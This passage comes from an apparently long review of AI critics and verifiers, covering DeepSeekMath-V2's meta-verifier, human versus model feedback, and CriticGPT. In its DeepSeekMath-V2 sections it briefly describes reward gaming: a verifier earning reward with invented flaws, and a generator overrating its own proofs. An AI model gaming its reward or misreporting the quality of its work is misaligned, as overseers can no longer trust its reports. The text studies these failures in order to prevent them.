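A simpler alternative is to have a stronger model write all the training data. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic on scores, reasons and suggestions from GPT-5, keeping only items for which two other companies' models gave the same score. GPT-5 also graded the critic's revisions, and by its grades they improved 73% of answers. Since the critic had learned GPT-5's standards, this is weaker evidence than the students' choices or a test suite would be.

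### DeepSeekMath-V2: turning expert scores into a reward

A proof has no tests to run and often no final answer to look up, and a correct conclusion can follow from bad reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. They call it a verifier, but it also acts as a critic because it describes a proof's flaws before scoring it.

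They gathered 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs and revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a generally sound proof with small errors or missing details received 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap received 0. The verifier learned to predict these scores, with the reward

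R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's. If the expert gave 0, a verdict of 0.5 earns half the reward and a verdict of 1 earns none. The verifier also had to keep to a set format, or it received nothing.

A verifier can earn this reward in full with a false criticism. For example, if an expert gave a proof 0 because it assumes what it sets out to prove, the verifier could also give it 0 for an arithmetic error that isn't there.

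To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts score the verifier's analyses as well, according to whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. On these scores they trained a meta-verifier, a model that reviews the review. The verifier's reward became

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's score for the analysis. Because the terms multiply, a correct verdict supported by an invented flaw now earns little or nothing.

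The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same. But the verifier had just been trained to raise those ratings, so they would probably have risen somewhat even if an expert would have seen no improvement.

Later work with expert labels confirms the problem. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares models' assessments of proofs with experts', first by verdict alone, then also by the stated reasons and the location of the error. The stricter test lowered the average combined score for valid and flawed proofs by 9 points. Even the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected only 55.8% of flawed proofs for reasons that matched the experts'. For gpt-oss-120B, the figure was 32.0%, although the model accepted more than 95% of valid proofs.

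### Training the generator to admit flaws

The verifier's score for a proof served as the reward for a proof generator. At first, the generator had a weakness familiar from Self-Refine. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct, even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded it for the assessment too:

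R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z), with R_Z = R_score(s′, s) × R_meta(Z).

R_Y and s are both the verifier's score for the proof, Z is the generator's assessment of its own work, and s′ is the score the generator gives itself. Suppose the verifier gives a proof 0.5. If the generator also gives it 0.5 and describes the gap accurately, it earns 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. If it gives itself 1, it earns at most 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50. When the verifier gives a proof 0, the generator earns 0.24 for an accurate assessment and nothing for giving itself 1. The largest reward, 1, goes to a correct proof with an accurate assessment, and this encourages the generator to find and repair flaws before it answers.

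As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labelled proofs to keep up. Experts could supply them, but each round took longer than the last. To speed this up, Shao and colleagues first had the verifier write several analyses of each proof for the experts to review. They noticed that extra analyses increased the chance of catching a real flaw, and that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. They then automated the experts' part.

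### The automatic labelling rule

The procedure labels a new proof as follows:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses, each with a score.
2. For every analysis that reports a flaw, with a score of 0 or 0.5, the model makes m separate checks of whether the flaw is real. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score.
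4. If none of the analyses contains a valid flaw, the proof receives 1.
5. Any other proof goes to an expert or drops out of the training data.

One example, with n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2, is a proof that the product of four consecutive positive integers is divisible by 24. The proof reads: "One of the four is a multiple of 4, one is a multiple of 3 and one is even. The product is therefore divisible by 4 × 3 × 2 = 24." The theorem is true, but the proof has a gap. The even number might be the multiple of 4, in which case the same factor is counted twice. The missing step is that four consecutive integers include two even numbers. An expert would probably give the proof 0.5.

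Suppose five of the eight analyses report no errors and score the proof 1, while the other three identify the double counting and score it 0.5. The model checks each of these three five times. All five checks confirm the first analysis, four confirm the second, and only two confirm the third, which explains the gap badly. Two valid analyses are enough for k = 2, so the proof receives 0.5. A majority vote over the eight scores would have given it 1.

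Suppose one of the five favourable analyses had given 0, on the false ground that four consecutive integers need not include a multiple of 3. The checks on that analysis reject it, so no valid analysis supports the lowest score. But the proof can't receive 1 either, because the other analyses found a valid flaw. Under the rule as Shao and colleagues word it, the proof gets no automatic label. One bad analysis can therefore keep a proof out of the training data, but it can't easily cause the proof to be labelled wrongly.

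The rule protects less well against a flaw that every analysis misses. If all eight analyses miss the double counting, the proof gets a score of 1, and the verifier trains on it as an example of a rigorous proof. Running more analyses helps only if they don't all miss the same flaw.

This procedure replaced human annotation entirely in the last two training iterations. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no figure. No experts were there to settle doubtful cases, so proofs without a clear label presumably dropped out, which would bias the later training data towards flaws the model could already confirm.

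### Which results experts graded

The finished model both writes proofs and checks them. Some of its published results rest on its own verifier's grades and others on those of mathematicians:

| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| 91 in-house competition problems, no refinement | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas | The model's own verifier |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), up to eight attempts in a row | Scores rose as the number of attempts grew | The model's own verifier |
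| IMO 2025, with large-scale search | Five of six problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024, with search | Four of six problems solved, part of a fifth | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a contest for undergraduates, with search | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the basic half, close to it on the advanced half | Experts |

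The shortlist test is the most direct evidence about refinement. The model wrote a proof and assessed it, then received both back with a request to fix the flaws. It repeated this until it gave itself a perfect score or reached the limit on attempts. On average, the final proofs scored considerably higher when the model was allowed more attempts. But the model had been trained to score well on the same verifier that graded these proofs, so a flaw that the verifier tends to miss would raise the measured gain. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini has the same weakness, since neither was trained against that verifier.

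To get the contest results, Shao and colleagues ran a much larger search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses before the first revision. In each round, they took the 64 proofs with the best average scores and paired each with eight of its analyses, giving priority to those that reported flaws. The model wrote a revised proof for every pair, up to 512 in a round. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 of its analyses or after 16 rounds. Experts then graded the proof with the highest score, so the contest results don't depend on the model's assessment of its own work.

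The highest human score in that Putnam contest was 90, and the model's one imperfect solution there had only minor errors. For each problem it fully solved, a proof had passed all 64 analyses, and when it failed, it could usually identify what was wrong with its own proof. Automated criticism was evidently good enough to guide a long search to correct proofs. It is less clear how much the critiques contributed, because there was no comparison with spending the same amount of computing on fresh proofs.

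DeepSeekMath-V2 phased people out of its critic's training. Experts scored the first proofs and the first analyses, then reviewed machine-written analyses for a time. The automatic rule relies on a verifier and a meta-verifier that both learned from the experts' scores. In 2026, several groups investigated whether the same cycle could have started without those scores.

### Starting without expert scores

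One option is to keep people but have them check samples. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected five verdicts on each proof from three models and kept the proof only if all five agreed. They grouped the proofs into batches by the source of the problem, the prompting method and the model that wrote the proof. People then audited a small part of each batch, and the whole batch was discarded if they disagreed with the models too often. Of 30 batches, 18 passed, with an average of 94.3% agreement between people and models. Training on the resulting 20,904 examples raised a 32-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy from 72.5% to 82.4% on proofs that people had labelled. Having people decide which machine labels to trust took less than a tenth of the hours that having them score the proofs would have taken.

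*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gets all its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, rather than from people. A Claude model writes a proof in numbered steps without feedback from Lean, giving each step both as a sentence of ordinary mathematics and in Lean's language. Lean then runs the formal steps in order. The sentences before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and everything after it count as incorrect. The verifier trained on these labels sees only the sentences, so it can check proofs that nobody has formalised.

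The model made the mistakes in these data while trying to prove the theorem, which avoids the main problem with planted errors. The labels can still be wrong, because a formal step can fail over a technicality when the mathematics is sound. A second model reads Lean's error message to identify such cases. In a first audit, another model found no mistake in 20 of 47 proofs labelled incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then discarded the kinds of failure that were mostly technical. In the two most common kinds they kept, the auditing model had still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound.

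The verifier trained on these noisy labels still did well. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model for the same number of updates on their 10,634 proofs and on PRM800K, the collection of human step judgements that SPC used. The version trained on Lean's labels scored higher on four of five benchmarks, including Hard2Verify, a set of difficult proofs (72.8 to 63.1). The version trained on human labels scored higher on ProcessBench (83.0 to 74.9), whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. This suggests a limit to the comparison, since the two training sets differ in the type of mathematics as well as in how it was labelled.

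The Lean-trained verifier chose a correct proof from 16 candidates for an olympiad problem 35.9% of the time, a small advantage over the 32.4% achieved by random choice. The experiments did not include revision, so they do not show whether the verifier's explanations would help a generator revise its proofs. The method also needs theorem statements already written in Lean, which exist for much of competition mathematics but for very little else.

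Wu and Raghunathan (2026) did test revision, in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. Their method uses the fact that a model finds flaws more easily when it can see a correct solution. One copy of a model, the teacher, reads the problem, the draft and a reference solution, then produces a verdict and feedback. Another copy, the student, sees only the problem and the draft, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each word of the feedback. The student also earns a reward for correct verdicts. At inference time, it works without the reference.

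They tested this on mathematics problems that the generator, Qwen3-8B, solved in fewer than a fifth of its attempts. With up to 20 rounds of feedback from the trained student, the generator solved 27.4% of them, compared with 20.6% when the critic was the same model without the training. On a separate set of science questions that the generator had never solved in preliminary sampling, it scored 1.5% without feedback, 2.1% with feedback from the untrained critic, and 21.0% with feedback from the trained student.

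Better verdicts could explain some of this, since a revision loop does better when it stops at the right moment. Wu and Raghunathan therefore repeated the mathematics test with perfect verdicts and varied only the written feedback. Compared with the uninformative message "Your solution appears to be incorrect", feedback from the untrained model added 5.2 points, and feedback from the trained model added a further 3.2. The written feedback mattered even when the verdicts were always correct.

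They also tried a version of DeepSeek's meta-verifier. They had no access to the original, so they had GPT-5.2 grade the critic's feedback, which had little effect. The experts' scores may have given DeepSeek's meta-verifier something that a general model lacks, but the two results are hard to compare because their critic was also far smaller and their problems had final answers.

No expert graded a draft or a critique for this method, but the teacher needs reference solutions. Wu and Raghunathan tested how much the results depend on them by training a version without them, in which the generator criticised its own drafts and earned a reward when the final answer was right. After 20 rounds at inference time, this generator solved 39.4% of the problems, compared with 43.3% for one trained with feedback from the student critic and 30.4% for one trained on final answers without any feedback.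 Most of the gain remained without reference solutions, but the reward still required a known correct answer to every training problem.

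## The case for keeping people: what human feedback adds

Critics that learn without human critiques still need a way to tell a good revision from a bad one, such as a test suite, a gold answer or a judge model. The case for keeping people begins with requests where none of these contains the relevant information. Suppose someone asks a model for a short speech for a colleague's retirement, and the draft includes a joke about her years in the Leeds office. The user knows that she left Leeds after a bitter dispute. An automated critic can check the speech's length, tone and grammar, but it has no way to learn about the dispute unless the user mentions it, and people often realise what they should have mentioned only when they see a draft.

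Another argument is that people notice errors that models miss, even on tasks with one right answer, because they have different knowledge and reason differently. This argument is easier to test. It may also weaken as models improve, whereas a critic could not learn about Leeds just by reasoning better.

### Programmers and GPT-4 on the same failing programs

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few direct comparisons of human and model feedback on the same drafts. Sixteen programmers, two per program, explained what was wrong with 40 GPT-4 programs that had failed their tests. GPT-4 also wrote two comments on each program, then attempted 25 repairs for every comment, whether human or its own. A repair counted as successful if it passed the tests.

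| Difficulty of the problem | Repairs that passed with GPT-4's comments (%) | Repairs that passed with human comments (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6 | 62.2 | 19.6 | 1.5 |
| Interview | 19.3 | 45.7 | 26.3 | 2.4 |
| Competition | 3.7 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| All | 33.3 | 52.6 | 19.3 | 1.6 |

Olausson and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's comments fell further behind people's as the problems got harder. This is true of the ratio of their repair success rates, but the gap in percentage points was narrowest on competition problems, where few repairs worked regardless of who wrote the comments.

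The researchers also read all 160 comments. On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 were clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. The programmers expressed uncertainty in 7 comments, and GPT-4 never did. The programmers also suggested large changes, such as switching to a different type of algorithm, slightly more often (23 comments to 18). Only two human comments contained blocks of code or pseudocode, so GPT-4 was not simply copying solutions that people had written for it.

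Olausson and colleagues attribute the human advantage to a mix of accuracy, suggestions for large changes and openness about uncertainty. Accuracy probably explains most of it. Among the comments that seemed correct, people and GPT-4 suggested large changes about equally often (21 of 73 and 13 of 48). A rough calculation suggests that their accurate comments were also about equally effective. If only accurate comments had led to successful repairs, the success rate per accurate comment would have been just under 58% for people and just over 55% for GPT-4.

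The experiment compares human feedback with self-criticism by a model from March 2023. Elsewhere in the study, GPT-3.5 repaired more programs with GPT-4's comments than with its own, and did better than it would have by writing the same number of new programs. Some of the programmers' advantage may therefore have come from not having written the faulty code. The study did not record how long people spent on each program, so the gain can't be weighed against the time it took. It also did not test how many of the 40 problems GPT-4 would have solved by starting afresh. In the larger experiments without people, GPT-4's self-repair beat writing the same number of fresh programs by at most 8%.

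### Two comparisons in which models did as well as people

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) got a different result with MINT, a benchmark in which a model works on a problem over several turns, can run code and receives feedback in words. GPT-4 normally plays the user who gives the feedback. To check whether GPT-4 was a fair substitute for a person, the researchers had annotators write one piece of feedback on each of 113 unfinished attempts at reasoning, coding and simulated household tasks. GPT-3.5 then continued with either the annotator's feedback or GPT-4's. It succeeded in 32.7% of cases with human feedback and 33.6% with GPT-4's, a difference of one task. Two other annotators found GPT-4's feedback more helpful in 54.9% of cases and the human feedback more helpful in 8.8%.

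The critic in this experiment was much stronger than the generator. Without feedback, GPT-4 solved 69.5% of MINT's problems and GPT-3.5 solved 36.2%. With feedback from GPT-4, GPT-3.5's score rose to 51.4%, but GPT-4's own score fell slightly to 68.8%. The results from MINT and from the 40 failing programs are therefore compatible, because a model may match a person at criticising a much weaker model's work and still do far worse than a person at criticising its own.

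The people giving feedback also differed. Olausson and colleagues recruited programmers to debug code, whereas MINT's annotators took 96 seconds on average and wrote as if they were chatting with ChatGPT. It is also unclear how much either kind of feedback helped in the 113 cases, because Wang and colleagues give no score for the same attempts without feedback.

Skill at solving problems also doesn't reliably predict skill at criticism. Feedback from CodeLlama-34B-Instruct, which solved only 17.1% of MINT's problems, raised GPT-3.5's score by 3.2 points. Feedback from a version of GPT-3.5 that solved more than twice as many lowered it by 10.4 points. So a person who couldn't solve a problem might still criticise an answer usefully. MINT warns that GPT-4 may be a poor stand-in for people on tasks such as policy-making, which call for nuanced judgements about human values, and the benchmark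 includes no tasks of that kind.

*Beyond Model Scaling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found little difference between feedback from people and from a model. Its method, Think-with-Me, gives feedback on reasoning in progress instead of on a finished draft. It pauses a reasoning model whenever the model writes a word such as "wait", which often marks the start of another round of checking or exploring. A reviewer reads the reasoning so far, judges whether it is sound and whether it has reached an answer, and tells the model to continue, stop, refine its work or change direction. The reasoning model had 7 billion parameters, and the reviewer was either a human volunteer or a 72-billion-parameter model whose instructions drew on REFINER's rules for feedback.

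| Benchmark | Correct with model feedback (%) | Correct with human feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 92.2 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 65.6 | 61.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 55.6 | 61.1 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 66.7 | 64.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.7 | 34.4 |

The model was ahead on four benchmarks and the volunteers on two, but each score is based on only 90 answers, so a single answer changes it by 1.1 points. The averages are almost identical, at 68.5% for the model and 67.9% for the volunteers.

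The set-up gave the volunteers little room to contribute anything a model lacked. They followed the same two criteria as the model, with a set type of guidance for each combination of the two. On each AIME 2025 question, they intervened about six times and gave 56 tokens of feedback in 60 seconds, or about nine tokens and ten seconds per intervention. At this pace a person can redirect the model but can hardly check its mathematics. Wang and colleagues recommend using the model as the reviewer by default and letting a person take over for difficult or safety-critical tasks. Their results support the default, at least for problems with known answers, but the researchers did not test whether a person who took over would do better with more time.

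### Complaints from real users

None of these experiments involved feedback from the person who had made the request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied such feedback in real conversations with chat models. They had a model search the conversations for messages in which users criticised an answer, for example by pointing out a mistake or rephrasing the request. They then had two other models revise 1,000 of the criticised answers, once with the user's message and once without. Including the message raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one, Qwen3-8B.

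These figures leave out the feedback for which people are hardest to replace. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only complaints that would apply to anyone who asked the same question, which were 47.9% of the total. Their example of an excluded complaint comes from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. No critic could have predicted that, as in the Leeds example. The remaining complaints were mostly about faults that a careful reader might have found, so they test whether people notice errors more than whether people know what they wanted.

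The experiment also did not include a separate critic, which might have spotted many of the same faults. It only compared the user's message with no feedback at all.

The way success was measured is a further problem. A judge model decided whether each revision had dealt with the user's complaint. When people checked 65 of its decisions, leaving out two that they lacked the knowledge to assess, their agreement with the judge was only 0.24 after correction for chance, compared with 0.81 on artificial errors. Real complaints are often vague, and "that's wrong" gives the judge little to check a revision against. The measure also favours the revision written with the complaint in view, because it counts whether the revision did what the complaint asked, not whether the answer as a whole is better. The 19-point gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

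The results for artificial errors are more reliable but say less about people, because the model that planted each error also wrote the "user" feedback. Since it knew exactly what it had changed, it was in effect an oracle critic. The larger model repaired 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. For the smaller model, the amount of detail made a large difference:

| Feedback | Errors repaired by the smaller model (%) |
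|---|---|
| None | 49.2 |
| States that something is wrong | 59.5 |
| Names the problem | 65.9 |
| Says how to fix it | 80.8 |

Even a bare complaint was worth about ten points. Users often provide at least that much without anyone asking them to.

### Judge models and the value of feedback

When feedback had led the larger model to repair an artificial error, the judge model picked the repaired version as the better revision only about half the time. With real complaints, the share fell to 34%. In the other cases, the judge chose the version that had not dealt with the complaint or declared a tie. Some of this may be due to the unreliable measure the researchers used to decide which revision should win.

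The judge could usually detect the errors when it compared an original answer with the corrupted copy, choosing the original at least 96% of the time. Those two texts were otherwise nearly identical, whereas two separate revisions can differ in many ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions without feedback more often changed the style, while revisions with feedback more often changed the facts, logic or completeness. They suspect that the judge rewards better presentation and overlooks the remaining error.

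A further test examined whether a model is a worse judge of errors that it cannot repair alone. Gemini 3 Flash, the larger of the two revising models, compared pairs of revisions by the smaller one. In each pair, only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error. Gemini chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could have repaired the error without help, and in 72.2% where it would have needed feedback. Both figures are well above chance. The errors were planted and a model wrote the feedback, so this was not a test on real complaints. The judge may lack the same knowledge that it lacked when revising, or some errors may be hard for everyone, including people, to find and judge.

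This bias matters for training as well as evaluation. Yu and colleagues rewarded their critic when a judge model preferred the revision to the draft. If the judge tends to miss the most valuable corrections, this training rewards the critic less often for asking for them.

Judge bias might also explain an earlier and less favourable result. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for answers that users had criticised, one from the original request alone and one that also used the old answer and the user's criticism. A reward model, which scores answers numerically, rated the version written with the criticism higher in only 48% of cases. This fell to 19% when the reward model could not see the criticism.

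The 19% is easy to explain, since a vegan recipe may look like a strange reply to somebody who seems to have asked for any pasta dish. The 48% is harder to dismiss, because the reward model was given the user's criticism. But the version with feedback was at a disadvantage because it built on an old answer, usually by a weaker model, while the other version started afresh. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the reviser the old answer in both conditions, so their comparison better isolates the effect of the feedback.

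Liu and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the new answers, using conversations from two sources. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, models trained on answers that used the criticism scored higher than models trained on fresh answers in three of four cases. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, they scored lower in all four, in one case 31.8 compared with 51.7. The researchers suggest that a model trained to infer users' unspoken wishes may become worse at following clear instructions. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, so judge bias could also be part of the reason here.

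Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised models for agreeing to requests the models should have refused. Users may know best what they want, but a developer has good reasons not to train a model on all their feedback. Even a complaint that helps improve one answer can be a poor example to train on for other conversations.

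### What developers do with suggestions

Code review offers evidence on a much larger scale, this time about how people respond to critiques. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Many reviewers suggested specific replacements for a few lines of code. Developers adopted 56.5% of the 25,673 suggestions from human reviewers and 16.6% of the 88,011 from AI agents.

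A suggestion counted as adopted if a later change altered the line in question, the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original code, and the change survived into the final version of the project. By this measure, people and agents each made about 14,500 adopted suggestions. The agents also made about 73,000 suggestions that developers did not use, compared with about 11,000 from people, and somebody had to read those or decide to ignore them.

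However, adoption is a poor measure of correctness. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. In 28.7%, the suggestion was wrong or would have broken the code. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the critique was useful even though the proposed code was not. In 16.4%, the change was unnecessary. The sample may not be typical, because at least 85% of agent-initiated reviews ended after the agent's first turn, without a reply. Developers can also adopt bad suggestions, particularly from a senior colleague whose approval they need.

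People and agents also reviewed different code. A human reviewer may suggest a change only when confident it is worth making, while an agent may comment on everything it notices. That would lower the agents' adoption rate even if they found just as many real faults. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that AI tools may have written some of the comments from human accounts. The 40-point gap shows that developers found human suggestions more usable, but it doesn't measure how much better human reviewers are at finding errors.

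Human reviewers often asked about the author's intentions. Such questions made up 31% of their opening comments on code written by people, while more than 95% of the agents' comments reported a defect or proposed an improvement. Developers were most likely to adopt human suggestions that passed on knowledge of the project, such as the new name of a class or a local convention. They adopted 75.8% of these suggestions, which agents hardly ever made.

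A lack of project knowledge is easier to fix than ignorance of the dispute in Leeds. Names and conventions are usually in the project's files, and Zhong and colleagues propose that agents look them up before commenting. If the reason for an unusual design exists only in its author's memory, a reviewer has to ask the author.

Nearly all the code that agents reviewed came from human accounts, so the study mostly measures how often people adopted the agents' suggestions. Those developers could reject a suggestion that would have broken their program. A model revising its own draft in an automated loop may be less selective, so the same flawed suggestions could do more damage.

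### People in training, models at inference time

A middle position between keeping people and replacing them is that people are needed to train a critic but not to use it. For example, DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier first learned from experts' scores, and OpenAI's CriticGPT learned from human critiques and went on to find more bugs than paid contractors did.

NVIDIA applied this idea to general requests in its HelpSteer3 project in 2025. People wrote feedback on model responses, and NVIDIA used it to train one model to give feedback and another to revise responses using that feedback. Once trained, the two models can repeatedly critique and revise a response without a person.

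*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses HelpSteer3 data to test whether people's written critiques teach a model more than their verdicts alone. The models read a request and two responses, wrote a critique of both and chose the better one. The usual training method rewards only the choice, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. In one example, a model correctly chose the first of two answers about the French Revolution, but it praised that answer's structure and called both answers factually correct. The human critic had preferred the first answer because the other contained historical errors. The researchers estimate that 20–30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, even from leading models.

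They therefore added a reward for making the same main points as the human critic:

R is −1 if the output has the wrong format, 0 if the choice is wrong, and 1 + λ·R_process if the choice is right.

R_process is 1 if the model's main points are similar enough to the person's, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the critique counts. With λ = 0.5, the model that praised the structure of the French Revolution answer would receive a reward of 1, and one that identified the historical errors would receive 1.5. The two models trained this way, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, became better at choosing the preferred response than the same models trained on verdicts alone.

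A small test suggests that the human text helped because it contained information that models did not reliably work out for themselves. The researchers asked other models to decide whether each of 49 critiques was sound. GPT-5 mini was right in 49.0% of cases when it judged the critique directly, and in 85.7% when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 73.5% to 91.8%.

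But Wang and colleagues did not test revision in this experiment, and better choices between two responses do not guarantee better revisions. The closest test of the middle view is an older study, RL4F, in which critics trained partly on human critiques came close to people on summaries but fell far short on planning. Those critics were small, so a current model trained on the same critiques might do much better.

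Training on human critiques can teach a model what people in general object to. It might learn that jokes about a retiring colleague's past are risky, and advise the user to check them. The user would still have to supply the fact about Leeds, but this takes much less effort than hiring reviewers, since the user is going to read the speech anyway.

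## The case for combining the two: critics that assist human reviewers

Anyone who knows the retiring colleague can judge the speech without help, but a person checking three hundred lines of unfamiliar code alone will probably miss something. Supporters of a combined approach want a critic to search the output for possible faults and a person to decide which are real. They assume that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding it. DeepSeek's researchers relied on the same assumption when they automated their experts' work, but it can also be a reason to keep people, since someone may recognise a bug that a critic points out even if they would never have found it themselves.

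Much of the early work came from OpenAI, which was trying to solve a problem in training. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters overlook a certain kind of flaw, training can teach a model to produce answers that look good but contain that flaw. A critic could help raters notice it, and people would still give the ratings.

### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this idea on summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They asked people to read a passage and a summary of one aspect of it, then list the summary's flaws. In one example, the summary says a story is set in a medieval kingdom. The story ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve", so a good critique would point out that the setting is a video game.

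People who could see a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who could not. When a summary was deliberately misleading, they found the intended flaw 50% more often. The critic had learned from human examples, and the full training data contained tens of thousands of human-written critiques, revisions and judgements of critiques.

Most of the flaws that assisted people reported came directly from the model. The number of model critiques they used was about the same as the number of flaws that unassisted people found. If the assisted total was 50% higher, assisted people added only about half as many flaws of their own as unassisted people found. The model may already have made some of their points, but they may also have searched less carefully once they had its list.

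Saunders and colleagues also examined whether a model can detect a flaw without being able to describe it. They asked the model whether an answer contained any flaws and calculated

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

where P(Yes) and P(No) are the probabilities the model gives to each reply. They then compared how well these scores identified flawed answers with how well the model's written critiques did. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but there was no clear sign that their critiques were catching up with their scores. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into words.

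This matters for assistance because a person can check a specific criticism but can do little with a bare probability that something is wrong. A less worrying explanation may be that a model gives a clumsy summary a high probability of error because clumsy summaries often contain errors, without having identified a particular one it could describe.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique programs written by ChatGPT. In one case, ChatGPT had written a function that was meant to open only files in the folder "/safedir". It checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also have opened files in "/safedir2". CriticGPT quoted the faulty line, explained the security risk and suggested a safer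 check.

Most of the training data came from the following process:

1. A contractor edits a program by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one based on their own description. They rate each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the bug, whether it missed anything serious and whether it reported problems that were invented or trivial.
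3. A reward model learns to predict the contractors' overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

To make the bugs hard to find, the researchers gave contractors access to a critic and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. A known bug also made critiques easier to rate. On unaltered programs, contractors agreed less about which critique was better, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse.

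A longer critique is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues handled this with a search at inference time. The critic writes 28 critiques of each program, and the system picks the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of passages criticised.

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 3.0 and one with four comments scores 2.6. The shorter critique wins 3.2 to 3.0 when λ = 0.1, but the longer one wins 3.8 to 3.6 when λ = 0.3. Developers can therefore choose how cautious the critic should be without retraining it.

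Collecting the contractors' bugs and ratings took several months, and the reward model was also trained on human ratings from ChatGPT's data collection. CriticGPT could therefore operate without people only at inference time.

### CriticGPT against contractors, and with them

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT's critiques with those of contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what wrote them. They preferred the model's critiques 63% of the time for programs with natural errors, and more than 80% of the time for programs with inserted bugs.

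The choice of programs probably favoured the human critics. A person had already caught the natural errors during ordinary rating work, and contractors had deliberately made the inserted bugs difficult for a critic. But CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs, which may partly explain why it did better on them. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries. They accept that some people could outperform the model.

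Contractors also worked in teams with CriticGPT, where they could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They often deleted comments but added new ones less often. These teams wrote much more thorough critiques than contractors working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs, though still more than unassisted contractors did.

A more cautious critic would also have raised fewer false alarms, but it would have missed more real bugs. The teams did better than any setting of λ could because the contractors deleted false comments while keeping most of the useful ones. The contractors mainly filtered the critic's output, and there was little sign that they found bugs it had missed.

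Another test used ChatGPT training answers, mostly without code, that a human rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors rechecked the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that it had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second rater reassessed "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating fell by a similar amount only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Some contractors may also have accepted a criticism because it sounded convincing.

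McAleese and colleagues did not test whether better critiques led to better models, because repeating the training with and without assistance would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would help, and warned that a critic could add its own consistent biases to people's ratings. The programs in their study were also short, and the critic could not look at other files.

### A code reviewer in daily use

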